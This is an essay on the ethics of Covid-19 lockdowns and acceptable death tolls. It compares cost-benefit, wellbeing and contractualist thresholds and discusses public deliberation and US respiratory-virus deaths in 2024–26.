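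The estimate also suggests that a strict standard of evidence can lead to more deaths. On 16 March, when the Inquiry thinks the lockdown should have started, Britain had reported 55 deaths from Covid, and ministers would have had to confine the country on the basis of a projection published that day. Brennan and colleagues would call acting on that projection a failure of duty, but if the Inquiry's figure is even roughly right, waiting a week for better evidence led to thousands of deaths.

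The American political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee reached a much harsher verdict in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that planners before 2020 had doubted that closing schools and businesses would do much good, that governments abandoned those plans without new evidence, and that officials and academics treated it as unacceptable to point out the harms of closures. They found that before vaccines arrived, Democratic states, which generally had longer closures, did no better on Covid deaths than Republican ones. This is weaker evidence against lockdowns than it looks, because the virus reached New York and New Jersey before almost any closures, and states often tightened their rules because things were going badly.

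Their complaint about public debate doesn't depend on that comparison. In May 2020 Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, dismissed as absurd the idea of asking Americans how many lives they would lose to reopen the economy. New York began to reopen that month, while people there were still dying of Covid. Cuomo had evidently decided the remaining risk was low enough, but he had refused to discuss how low it needed to be.

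## Lockdown in 2020: weighing its burdens against the deaths it prevented

Economists were more willing than Governor Cuomo to compare lives with lost income. Cost-benefit studies followed the first lockdowns, and they count lost liberty as a burden, like losing a job or months of school, rather than as the violation of a right that enough deaths can override. In these studies, a lockdown is justified if the benefit of preventing deaths outweighs all the burdens together. The threshold is then the number of prevented deaths at which the benefit equals the burdens, and we should be able to calculate it.

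### The price of the British lockdown

Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID-19*, judged the British lockdown of March to June 2020 by the standard the health service applies to new drugs. They measured its benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service should offer, generally expects a treatment to cost no more than about £30,000 for each QALY it adds.

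Miles and colleagues used £30,000 per QALY and also tried £60,000. They assumed that each person the lockdown saved would otherwise have lost 5 or 10 QALYs, and that it saved between 20,000 and 440,000 people. To get the higher number, they started from the roughly 500,000 deaths that Ferguson's team had projected for an unchecked epidemic and subtracted 60,000 for the deaths that occurred. According to Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, they had no solid evidence for the lower number. At the two extremes, the benefit is

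20,000 × 5 × £30,000 = £3 billion

440,000 × 10 × £60,000 = £264 billion.

They measured the cost as the fall in national output, which they put at between 9 and 25 per cent of a year's GDP, or roughly £200 billion to £550 billion. The lockdown was therefore worth it only if the benefit matched their highest estimate and the cost was near the bottom of the range. They concluded that the government should substantially ease the general restrictions and rely on more targeted measures.

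We can also use their figures to work out how many deaths the lockdown had to prevent, by dividing its cost by the value of preventing one death. With the lowest cost, 10 QALYs per death and NICE's figure, that is

£200 billion ÷ (10 × £30,000) ≈ 667,000 deaths.

| Value of a QALY | QALYs lost per death | Crossover if lockdown cost £200 billion | Crossover if it cost £550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
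| £60,000 | 10 | 333,000 deaths | 917,000 deaths |
| £60,000 | 5 | 667,000 deaths | 1.83 million deaths |
| £30,000 | 10 | 667,000 deaths | 1.83 million deaths |
| £30,000 | 5 | 1.33 million deaths | 3.67 million deaths |

The crossover point moves in proportion to each assumption. If each death takes away half as many years of life, the lockdown has to prevent twice as many deaths to break even. Within this one study, the crossover point ranges from 333,000 to 3.67 million deaths depending on the assumptions, an elevenfold difference.

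If the virus had infected all 67 million people in the United Kingdom and killed 0.9 per cent of them, about 600,000 would have died, not counting the extra deaths once hospitals were full. Every threshold in the table except the lowest is higher than that, so on these assumptions a lockdown that prevented all of those deaths would have met only the lowest. Some people will take this as a reason to oppose lockdowns, and others as a reason to doubt the £30,000 figure.

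Miles defended the figure in an article for Imperial College London, arguing that the health service already uses it to make decisions. This is partly an argument about fairness. If the health service won't pay £50,000 for an extra year of a cancer patient's life, it is hard to explain why the country should pay more for a year of a Covid patient's. The Cambridge philosophers John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, object that the health service's rule isn't a general guide to trade-offs. NICE has to be strict because an expensive drug takes money from other patients, but most of the cost of a lockdown falls outside the health budget.

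The cost is uncertain too. Miles explained in the same article that £200 billion is two-thirds of the output Britain lost in 2020, and that it leaves out later losses, missed medical treatment and the damage to education. But people's own caution caused some of the lost output. If the lockdown caused only a third of that loss, it cost £100 billion, and the crossover point on NICE's figure falls to 333,000 deaths.

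Comparing Britain with Sweden, which had few compulsory restrictions, is one way to separate the effects of lockdown from those of people's own caution. *Exploratory comparison of Healthcare costs and benefits of the UK's Covid-19 response* estimates that Britain's response brought health benefits worth £1,416 per person, valuing a QALY at £20,000. Britain lost £3,075 of output per person in total, or £1,455 if Sweden's loss is taken as the baseline. Against that baseline, costs slightly exceed benefits, but valuing a QALY at £21,000 would make the benefits larger. The comparison is inconclusive because the estimate of QALYs saved ranges from 0.32 million to 3.65 million.

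### An American study with the opposite result

The economist Linda Thunström and her colleagues found that social distancing in the United States had a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. Iwamoto discusses their study alongside the British one. For every 1,000 Americans, distancing cost about $21.8 million and saved 3.75 lives. Thunström and her colleagues valued each life at $10 million, so the benefit was $37.5 million. The benefit would have equaled the cost if distancing had saved about 2.2 lives per 1,000 people, or about 720,000 nationwide.

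The American study estimated a cost per person several times higher than Miles and colleagues did, and fewer lives saved per person. It still found restrictions worthwhile because it valued each life at $10 million, more than twenty times the £300,000 that NICE's figure implies for ten years of life. At the American value, the British lockdown had to prevent only about 30,000 deaths to justify its cost. American distancing, at the British value, had to save about 50 lives per 1,000 people, more than the virus could have killed.

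Iwamoto finds that in six studies of Britain and America, estimates of the cost per life saved mostly vary much less than the values placed on a life. He thinks the high values probably overstate the benefit, because they are based on very small risks and an average life expectancy, whereas most people who died of Covid were old. British researchers who favoured a higher value than NICE's used £2 million per life. If that is the value of about 40 remaining years, one year is worth £50,000, and preventing a Covid death that would take away ten years is worth £500,000. A £200 billion lockdown would then have to prevent 400,000 deaths for its benefit to equal its cost. If every life counts for £2 million regardless of age, it would have to prevent 100,000.

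Whether to count lives or years is a moral choice that better data won't settle. The American philosopher Frances Kamm wrote, after Covid had killed 500,000 Americans, that the same number of deaths would have done more harm to the people who died if most had been young and healthy. The choice can also change the verdict on a policy. *Lives saved and lost in the first six month of the US* (Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues, 2022) compared the deaths that American policy may have averted with those that the economic downturn may have caused. It found that the policy saved more lives than were lost to the downturn, but it was unclear whether the policy also saved more QALYs, because people who die as a result of a recession tend to be younger.

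### What the calculations leave out

Counting only deaths understates the benefit of lockdown, because the virus also makes survivors ill. In one American study that Iwamoto reviews, avoiding illness accounts for about half of the benefit. If the same were true in Britain, every crossover point in the table would fall by about half.

Hospital capacity matters even more. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* puts the benefit of a British lockdown at about 8 per cent of annual GDP if every patient who needs a hospital bed gets one. If hospitals run out of beds, the benefit is at least 30 per cent of GDP in every country compared. Miles and colleagues considered costs of 9 to 25 per cent, which all lie between those two figures. At any of those costs, the benefit of lockdown therefore exceeds its cost if hospitals run out of beds, but not if they can cope. This is still a crossover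 point because each death counts for as much as before, even though deaths rise steeply when the beds run out.

In *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, Kent (2020) criticised Miles and colleagues for leaving out the value of future treatments. But Iwamoto points out that if a country needs further lockdowns to keep people alive until those treatments arrive, the benefit can't all be attributed to the first. Timing mattered a great deal in Israel. According to *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality*, each death prevented cost about $10.6 million in the first lockdown, about $3 million in the second and about $61,000 in the first vaccination campaign. At $10 million per life, the first lockdown cost slightly more than it was worth and the second cost far less.

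### Measuring satisfaction with life

A fall in GDP is a poor measure of what it is like to spend three months at home. In April 2020 the philosophers Peter Singer and Michael Plant proposed comparing the effects of lockdown and the disease on wellbeing, measured by how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Unemployment, for example, makes people much less satisfied, and we could weigh that loss against the wellbeing people gain by living longer, without putting a price on either.

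Joffe (2021) explains the usual unit, the WELLBY, in *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*. One WELLBY is one point of self-rated life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Healthy people typically answer 8, and people who don't mind whether they go on living answer 2, so a year of ordinary life is worth 6 WELLBYs and a death ten years early loses 60.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that a lockdown makes all 67 million people in Britain half a point less satisfied for three months. It costs

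67 million × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 8.4 million WELLBYs,

and the crossover point is about 140,000 deaths. If people are a whole point less satisfied, it is 280,000. It also depends on where we put the level at which life is no better than death. If that level is 0 instead of 2, a year of ordinary life is worth 8 WELLBYs and the crossover point falls from 140,000 to about 105,000.

This method uses neither NICE's figure nor the $10 million, and it can include loneliness and boredom, which GDP misses. But it adds up small losses to millions of people who are still fairly content, and some philosophers think those losses shouldn't be weighed against anyone's death.

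### Complaints about coffee

John and Curran imagine a cost-benefit analysis that narrowly favours lockdown. A representative of the Costa Coffee chain then presents good evidence that very many people are slightly frustrated at missing their daily coffee, and including their frustration would turn the analysis against lockdown. John and Curran think the frustration is irrelevant, however many people feel it, but that missing basic schooling is relevant because it is serious enough to set against a death.

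They also argue that adding up costs and benefits hides the difference between people who spread a disease and people who catch it. Suppose a cost-benefit analysis favoured forcing all women between 50 and 70 to have regular breast screening. Forcing them would still seem wrong, because a woman who skips screening endangers nobody else. A student who goes to parties during an epidemic does endanger other people, so the state may restrict the student even if the restriction does the student no good.

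John and Curran prefer contractualism, a theory that the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon developed. On this theory, a policy is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. To test this, we compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against the policy with the strongest complaint that any one person has against the alternative, without adding up different people's complaints.

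Since everyone might infect someone else, John and Curran start from a strict lockdown of the whole population and let each group argue for an exception. Schoolchildren lose a lot by staying at home and face little danger from the virus. If their complaint against staying at home is stronger than anyone else's complaint against their return, schools should reopen. Students in Cambridge, where infections were low, would have a better case for going out than students in Manchester, where they were high.

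On John and Curran's view, the number of deaths is irrelevant in itself. The Imperial figures imply that someone over 80 had about a 7 per cent risk of dying in an unchecked epidemic. That person has the same complaint in Iceland as in India, though the total number of deaths would differ enormously. The threshold is the level of risk to one person at which that person's complaint is as strong as a schoolchild's. John and Curran don't say where this crossover point lies, or how many months of missed school are as bad as a 7 per cent risk of death. They describe their view as a framework for debate, not a recipe for reaching decisions.

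If totals never counted, every school would have to close even when only one old person in the country faced that risk, provided nothing else could remove it. John and Curran avoid this unwelcome result by accepting partial aggregation, as Voorhoeve does. In their example, ending a lockdown gives a million older people a complaint of strength 0.4 each, and continuing it gives 500,000 potential cancer patients, whose diagnoses it delays, a complaint of strength 0.7 each. The older people's complaints total 400,000 and the cancer patients' total 350,000, so the lockdown should continue. If there were more than about 571,000 cancer patients, it should end.

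John and Curran call these strengths arbitrary and use the numbers only to show the method. But the example contains both kinds of threshold, an ordinary crossover point among relevant complaints and a jump where a complaint becomes serious enough to count at all. Suppose one lockdown gives 1,000 people a 10 per cent risk of dying from a late diagnosis, and another gives a million people a 1 in 10,000 risk. We expect 100 deaths from each. John and Curran would count the first group's complaints and could dismiss the second's as too small to matter beside Covid. If the second group had 100 million people, dismissing their complaints would mean dismissing 10,000 expected deaths.

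Bognar (2024), in *So severe and close restraint*, argues that contractualists who accept partial aggregation must in some cases either add up harms that are supposed to be irrelevant or ignore substantial harms to many people to prevent slightly greater harms to a few. He also thinks that a theory that tends to put lives before livelihoods will favour harsher restrictions and neglect the presumption of liberty. John and Curran's starting point seems to support this, since they assume a lockdown and ask people to justify being released from it.

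Bognar would keep cost-benefit analysis and use the presumption to choose between policies with similar totals. We may then choose a loose policy even if it does slightly more harm overall than a strict one. This moves the crossover point in favour of liberty, but someone has to decide how much extra harm to allow.

### Forty million lost years

Lockdowns caused serious harms as well as trivial ones like losing a coffee. In *Moral Reasoning in a Pandemic* (2020), Kamm discusses an estimate by the economist Nick Bloom that being shut in and suffering economic trauma could shorten a person's life by a year. In Kamm's example, as course notes from Pomona College present it, 40 million people each lose a year. Their combined loss equals that of 4 million people who each die ten years early. Anyone who decides by adding up years would therefore have to let up to 4 million such people die to prevent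 the smaller losses.

Kamm rejects adding up losses across people. She compares people in pairs and gives priority to whoever would be worse off. None of the 40 million people under lockdown loses more than a year, while each person who dies of Covid typically loses more than that. So the deaths matter more, and they would still matter more if 400 million people were under lockdown. Her view sets no minimum number of deaths for lockdown to be justified.

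A year of life is a much more serious loss than a headache, though. By Voorhoeve's test, it can probably be weighed against a death, because most of us think you may keep a year of your own life rather than save a stranger from dying. If so, enough of these losses could outweigh a death, and there is a crossover point after all.

The comparison also depends on what makes someone worse off. Suppose an 80-year-old dies of Covid and loses five years of life, while a 40-year-old loses a job and, as a result, will die at 79 instead of 80. The 80-year-old loses more years, but the 40-year-old has the shorter life. Kamm thinks it fairer to favour a younger patient for a scarce ventilator, because the older one has already had the years that the younger one would lose. If we apply the same reasoning to lockdown, the 40-year-old has the better claim.

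### What lockdown's losers are owed

Even if a lockdown saves enough lives, some people lose far more by it than they gain. In *Justifying Lockdown* (2020), the philosophers Christian Barry and Seth Lazar ask what we owe these people. A cost-benefit total can't settle this, because it hardly changes if the government taxes office workers to replace a waiter's lost wages. The money only moves from some people to others. Iwamoto notes that the standard economic models implicitly assume that governments share out the losses this way.

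If we compare individual complaints, compensation makes a large difference. Britain paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, which left them with a much weaker complaint than someone who lost their whole income. A lockdown that would be unjustifiable to an unpaid waiter might be justifiable to a paid one, even if it prevented the same number of deaths. Compensation is then a condition of justifying a lockdown, however many deaths it prevents, unless we think an emergency can be grave enough to excuse a government from paying. A poor country that can't afford compensation might therefore need a stronger case for the same restrictions.

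Money can't make up for some of lockdown's burdens, such as a year of school with friends that a 16-year-old missed or a funeral that a widow couldn't hold.

### Restricting only some people

A government can also reduce the burden by confining fewer people. In *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* (2021), the bioethicists James Cameron, Julian Savulescu and their colleagues weigh utility both for the population and for each individual. They think a restriction may be justified if it greatly benefits the population and places only a small burden on the people it restricts. Because this weighing leaves out equality, they add a separate test of whether treating one group differently from another is proportionate.

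Weighing lockdown's burdens against the deaths it prevents can favour restricting only older people. An 80-year-old who stays at home loses company but avoids a considerable risk of death, so the net burden may be small, whereas a 20-year-old gains almost nothing. In an earlier article, Savulescu and Cameron argued that confining the young as well, just for the sake of equality, would be "levelling down", like blinding people who can see because others can't.

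Weighing burdens against deaths prevented across the population gives a crossover point. Weighing them for individuals gives a jump from justified to wrong if "little" is a firm limit, because a restriction that burdened each person slightly more than the limit would be wrong however many lives it saved. If saving enough lives can justify exceeding the limit, we need to know how many.

John and Curran reply that Savulescu and Cameron have misdescribed the choice. The young are better off than the old but can also infect them, so equality isn't the only reason to confine the young too. Confining them also stops them from endangering other people. This is right if the young would otherwise still infect many older people, for example through the carers who visit them.

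The invented wellbeing figures give a rough idea of what is at stake. About 9 million people in Britain were over 70. Ferguson's team expected full suppression to prevent roughly 200,000 more deaths than isolating only them, the sick and households with a sick member. Extending the confinement to the other 58 million people costs

58 million × 0.5 × 0.25 = 7.25 million WELLBYs.

The general lockdown has to prevent about 121,000 more deaths than the selective one if each death takes away ten years of life, and about 242,000 more if each takes away five. It prevents enough deaths to meet the first threshold but not the second.

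## How many Covid deaths were acceptable once restrictions ended

A government that lifts a lockdown has to show that the deaths it allows are not too many, just as a government that imposes one has to show that it will prevent enough deaths. British ministers faced this question in July 2021, when they were about to end nearly all of England's restrictions while cases were rising. Sajid Javid, the health secretary, wouldn't give a figure. "It's not about some number of deaths being acceptable, of course not," he told Sky News. His Labour opponent, Jon Ashworth, said he didn't think any avoidable deaths were acceptable.

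Cunliffe (2021), in *Is there an acceptable number of Covid-19 deaths?*, replied that Britain accepts avoidable deaths all the time. In 2019, 1,752 people died on its roads because it doesn't ban driving, and influenza had recently killed 3,500 to 23,000 people a year. Cunliffe is right, though Ashworth probably only meant that ministers should keep milder precautions such as masks. But the argument shows only that the acceptable number is above zero, not whether it is 1,000 or 100,000.

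Ministers may have had a number in mind. WSWS's *UK government* (2021), an article on a socialist website very hostile to Boris Johnson, repeats claims that unnamed government advisers made to the *i* newspaper that August. One adviser said that Johnson had privately accepted at least 30,000 more deaths over the next year, and would consider new restrictions only if the figure looked likely to pass 50,000. If so, his threshold was nearly twice the 26,408 deaths that Cameron and colleagues attribute to influenza in 2017/18, when the government imposed no restrictions on liberty in response.

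### What influenza can show

In September 2022 President Biden said the pandemic was over. The bioethicists Emily Largent and Franklin Miller responded in the Hastings Center's *How Many Covid-19 Deaths Should We Accept?* (2022). They thought a goal of no preventable deaths was not feasible, and that China had pursued that goal only through coercion that a liberal democracy would never accept. They also rejected leaving everything to personal responsibility, because some people have no sick pay or can't work from home.

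To find a position in between, they looked at deaths that Americans already accept. More than 42,000 people died on American roads in 2021, and lower speed limits would have saved many of them. Influenza killed between 12,000 and 52,000 Americans a year from 2010 to 2020, and the economy didn't shut down for it. Covid was then killing 481 Americans a day, or

481 × 365 = 175,565 a year,

which is more than three times the high figure for influenza. Largent and Miller concluded that this was unacceptable.

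They warn against assuming that a death toll is acceptable because people have tolerated it. Perhaps Americans should do more about influenza and road deaths too. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because if 52,000 deaths a year is already too many, 175,565 is worse. But the comparison works only if Covid deaths are about as easy to prevent as influenza deaths. It also depends on choosing influenza, since Covid would look acceptable beside tobacco, which kills more than 480,000 Americans a year. Influenza is a better comparison because people catch it from each other, but comparisons with contagious diseases can mislead too. According to The Conversation's *Learning to live with Covid*, tuberculosis killed around 100 in every 100,000 people a year in England and Wales at the start of the 20th century. That rate would mean about 67,000 deaths a year in Britain today, and nobody thinks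 this makes 67,000 Covid deaths acceptable.

The benchmark treats deaths in the worst recent year as the most that people would accept, but, as with Director and Freiman's argument about quarantines, putting up with that many deaths shows only that their limit is higher. The comparison can also make people reconsider the influenza deaths they used to accept. Nature's *How many COVID deaths are acceptable in a post-pandemic world?* (2021) reported that New Zealand's lockdowns had almost eliminated influenza, and that researchers there were discussing whether it was acceptable to go back to the old number of deaths. In Popular Science's *How to tell when the COVID pandemic is nearing its end*, the epidemiologist Susan Hassig said that having accepted influenza deaths doesn't mean we should feel the same about Covid.

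Largent and Miller have a better test. They ask what feasible measures could prevent the deaths, what those measures would cost and how much they would interfere with people's lives. Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year, and offering a cheap vaccine at work would save 15,000 of them. Allowing those deaths is hard to defend, even though the toll is well within the range for influenza. If another disease kills 60,000 and only a permanent lockdown would reduce the number, allowing the deaths may be justified. On this test, the number of deaths that would justify a measure depends on the measure, so no single number is acceptable in every case.

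### The case for an agreed number

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who had advised Biden's transition team, told the Los Angeles Times in March 2022 that the country needed "a national consensus on what the acceptable number of deaths is". In January he and two colleagues had proposed a threshold for weekly deaths, hospital admissions and infections from respiratory viruses. According to CIDRAP News' *Experts call on Biden administration to change pandemic plan*, crossing the threshold would trigger emergency measures, and hospitals could use it to plan beds and staffing.

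Osterholm then contributed to *Getting to and Sustaining the Next Normal* (2022), a Rockefeller Foundation plan by 23 experts. It said emergency restrictions should end when the main respiratory viruses together killed an average of no more than 0.5 people per million a day. For 330 million Americans, that is 165 deaths a day, or about 60,000 a year. The limit covers influenza, Covid and RSV, a virus that is most dangerous to babies and old people, so the more people influenza and RSV killed, the fewer Covid deaths it allowed.

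The experts chose 60,000 deaths because influenza and RSV together can kill that many people in a bad year without anyone declaring an emergency. Osterholm said "there was no magic to it at all", and that hospitals were much less likely to be strained below this level. Hospital strain is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain the choice of 60,000, since that many deaths in one winter would strain hospitals far more than the same number spread over a year.

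The plan says it doesn't mean that any deaths are acceptable, and it uses "tolerated" to mean accepted without emergency measures. So the number marks the point at which a government may stop treating the deaths as an emergency, though it must still try to prevent them. This is a more modest claim than calling the deaths acceptable, and easier to defend. The average American would still run a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 5,500, roughly 180 times the level that Britain's safety regulator calls broadly acceptable.

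Other people proposed very different figures. COVID Collaborative's *An End in Sight* (December 2022) called for near-zero Covid deaths and said the United States could achieve this within a year using existing tools. An Israeli government adviser told *Nature* that people there seemed to have settled on a few deaths a day. Perth, in Western Australia, locked down for three days over two infections.

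Even so, publishing a limit has an advantage over Javid's silence, because a government that exceeds its limit has to explain why. When the Los Angeles Times interviewed Osterholm, Covid alone was killing 626 Americans a day, nearly four times the plan's limit for all respiratory viruses, and 64 per cent of adults in a poll wanted to lift every remaining restriction. A government that did so would have been accepting at least that many deaths a day for the time being, whether or not it admitted this.

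### Who dies

Archard (2021), a philosopher writing for Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, argued in *An acceptable level of deaths?* against talking about an acceptable number of deaths at all. Archard complained that statistical modellers seemed to have shaped the government's idea of normality. Angela McLean, a senior government scientist, had herself said that what is acceptable is a question "for the whole of society". Archard wanted an informed public discussion in which people learned what the government was asking them to accept, and why.

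Archard's most important objection is about fairness. People under 65 in the poorest tenth of areas in England were almost four times as likely to die of Covid as those in the wealthiest tenth. Many people in the poorest areas couldn't choose where or how they worked. So it matters how the deaths are distributed, and a total doesn't show this.

Suppose that Covid would kill 400 people in a poor district and 100 in a rich one of the same size, and that the government can afford to prevent 100 deaths in one of them. Either way, 400 people would die. But spending the money on the rich district would be unfair to the poor one, where all 400 deaths would then occur. A limit on total deaths would allow both policies or rule out both.

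Age makes an even bigger difference than income. Silk, Prill and colleagues (2026), in *Respiratory Virus Activity*, counted 34,981 deaths on American death certificates that mentioned Covid between July 2024 and June 2025, and 88 per cent of those who died were 65 or over. That is about 1 death for every 2,000 Americans in that age group and 1 for every 70,000 younger ones. But a higher risk for older people is less obviously unfair than a higher risk for poorer people, because most of us will spend part of our lives in each age group, which is much less true of income groups.

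Largent and Miller mention vulnerable groups, but a reader commented on their essay that they ignored the large differences in death rates between racial and ethnic groups. Who is dying also affects how many deaths people will tolerate. The bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn told the Los Angeles Times that America united against polio, which mainly struck children, while the world was slower to respond to HIV, whose victims came mostly from a stigmatised minority. This is another reason not to treat past tolerance as a guide to what is right.

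In The Conversation, Savulescu and two colleagues argue that a government can't fully protect liberty, equality and life at once. Certificates that let vaccinated people go out would reduce deaths and preserve their freedom, but would treat unvaccinated people unequally. The influenza benchmark covers only deaths, not liberty or equality.

A government could meet part of Archard's objection by setting a limit for each group as well as a total, though it would have to decide which groups to count. Having no limit wouldn't help the people in the poor district, who would face the same risks without a figure they could hold ministers to. Archard doesn't rule out numbers that the public has properly discussed, but he rejects starting from the assumption that an awful thing can come in an acceptable form.

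### Asking the public

*How Should Governments Make COVID-19 Policy?* (2021), by the philosophers Justin Bernstein, Anne Barnhill and Travis Rieder in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains why it might matter that the public makes the decision. Citizens disagree about how to weigh deaths against freedom or work, and on some views a government that acts on its own answer fails to respect them, even if the answer is correct. It could instead hold a vote, or let a panel of randomly chosen citizens decide after hearing from experts. On a stricter view, a policy must be acceptable to every citizen, so a young bartender who would lose work could veto the closure of bars.

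Britain held some public discussions, but they didn't produce an acceptable number of deaths. Participants in Ipsos MORI's *COVID-19 winter 2021/22 public dialogue* (2021) mostly wanted to reopen cautiously. A Scottish citizens' panel recommended eliminating the virus or, failing that, suppressing it as far as possible, but didn't say what sacrifices would be acceptable.

In an Australian poll, The Essential Report's *Number of Covid-19 deaths acceptable to 'live with'* (2021), 61 per cent of people chose fewer than 100 deaths a year, and 3 per cent chose more than 5,000. By May 2022, more than 5,600 Australians had died of Covid that year, according to The Conversation (2022), and governments were still easing restrictions. People may have changed their minds, but the question also made a low answer easy, because it left out what people would have to give up to keep deaths below 100.

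*Public acceptability of non-pharmaceutical interventions to control a pandemic in the UK* (Loría-Rebolledo, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey to estimate how many more deaths people would accept for a lighter lockdown. In late 2020, about 4,100 adults chose repeatedly between two lockdowns that differed in strictness, length, job losses, excess deaths and other effects. On average, people in England would accept about 19,000 more deaths to have eight weeks of much milder rules with normal healthcare instead of four weeks of the strictest lockdown with routine healthcare postponed. People in Wales would accept less than a third as many relative to population.

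About one respondent in five always chose the option with the fewest deaths. They may be absolutists, or they may have wanted to finish a difficult questionnaire quickly.

This method gives a crossover point and is more informative than the Australian poll. But most respondents were under 55, and most of those who would die were much older, so a majority could easily accept deaths that would mostly happen to other people. A citizens' panel would at least have to hear from the people most at risk, but it could still outvote them.

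### Covid deaths in 2025 and 2026

Two official reports, both called *Respiratory Virus Activity*, now make it possible to compare the American plan's limit with what happened. Silk and colleagues give estimates for the 2024–25 season, and Winn, Anglin and colleagues (2026) cover 2025–26. The influenza figures come from *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Uptake, Illness and Economic Burden, and Vaccine Information Exposure*.

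| Estimated US deaths | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 45,000 | At least 23,000 by early April |
| RSV | 10,000–23,000 | 9,900–25,000 |
| Covid | 34,000–53,000 | 14,000–41,000 |
| Total | 89,000–121,000 | At least 47,000–89,000 |

In 2024–25 the three viruses killed 1.5 to 2 times as many people as the plan's limit allowed, and the country didn't return to emergency restrictions. The total for 2025–26 could be above or below the limit. The Covid estimates start in October, so they miss the late-summer wave.

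Whether a death toll counts as acceptable depends partly on how officials count deaths. The plan proposed using figures from the National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles death certificates. In 2024–25 only 672 death certificates mentioned RSV, while the models estimated at least 10,000 deaths from it. An official could therefore report a much lower total by using death certificates instead of model estimates, even if just as many people had died.

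By the influenza benchmark, the number of deaths from Covid alone now looks acceptable, since Covid probably kills no more Americans than influenza does in a bad year. Largent and Miller's other test is harder to pass. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The 2026-2027 Influenza (Flu) and COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026) reports that between 34 and 43 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over had a Covid vaccine each season from 2023 to 2026, compared with about 70 per cent for influenza. Winn and colleagues say doctors and patients still underuse antiviral drugs. Official advice is also unsettled. According to NCPA's *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026), the CDC has kept its July 2025 recommendations in force this winter because of legal uncertainty.

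Someone who turned down a free vaccine has a weak complaint against a government for no longer restricting other people. But states reported 31 Covid deaths among children between late September 2025 and June 2026, and 11 of those children were too young to be vaccinated.
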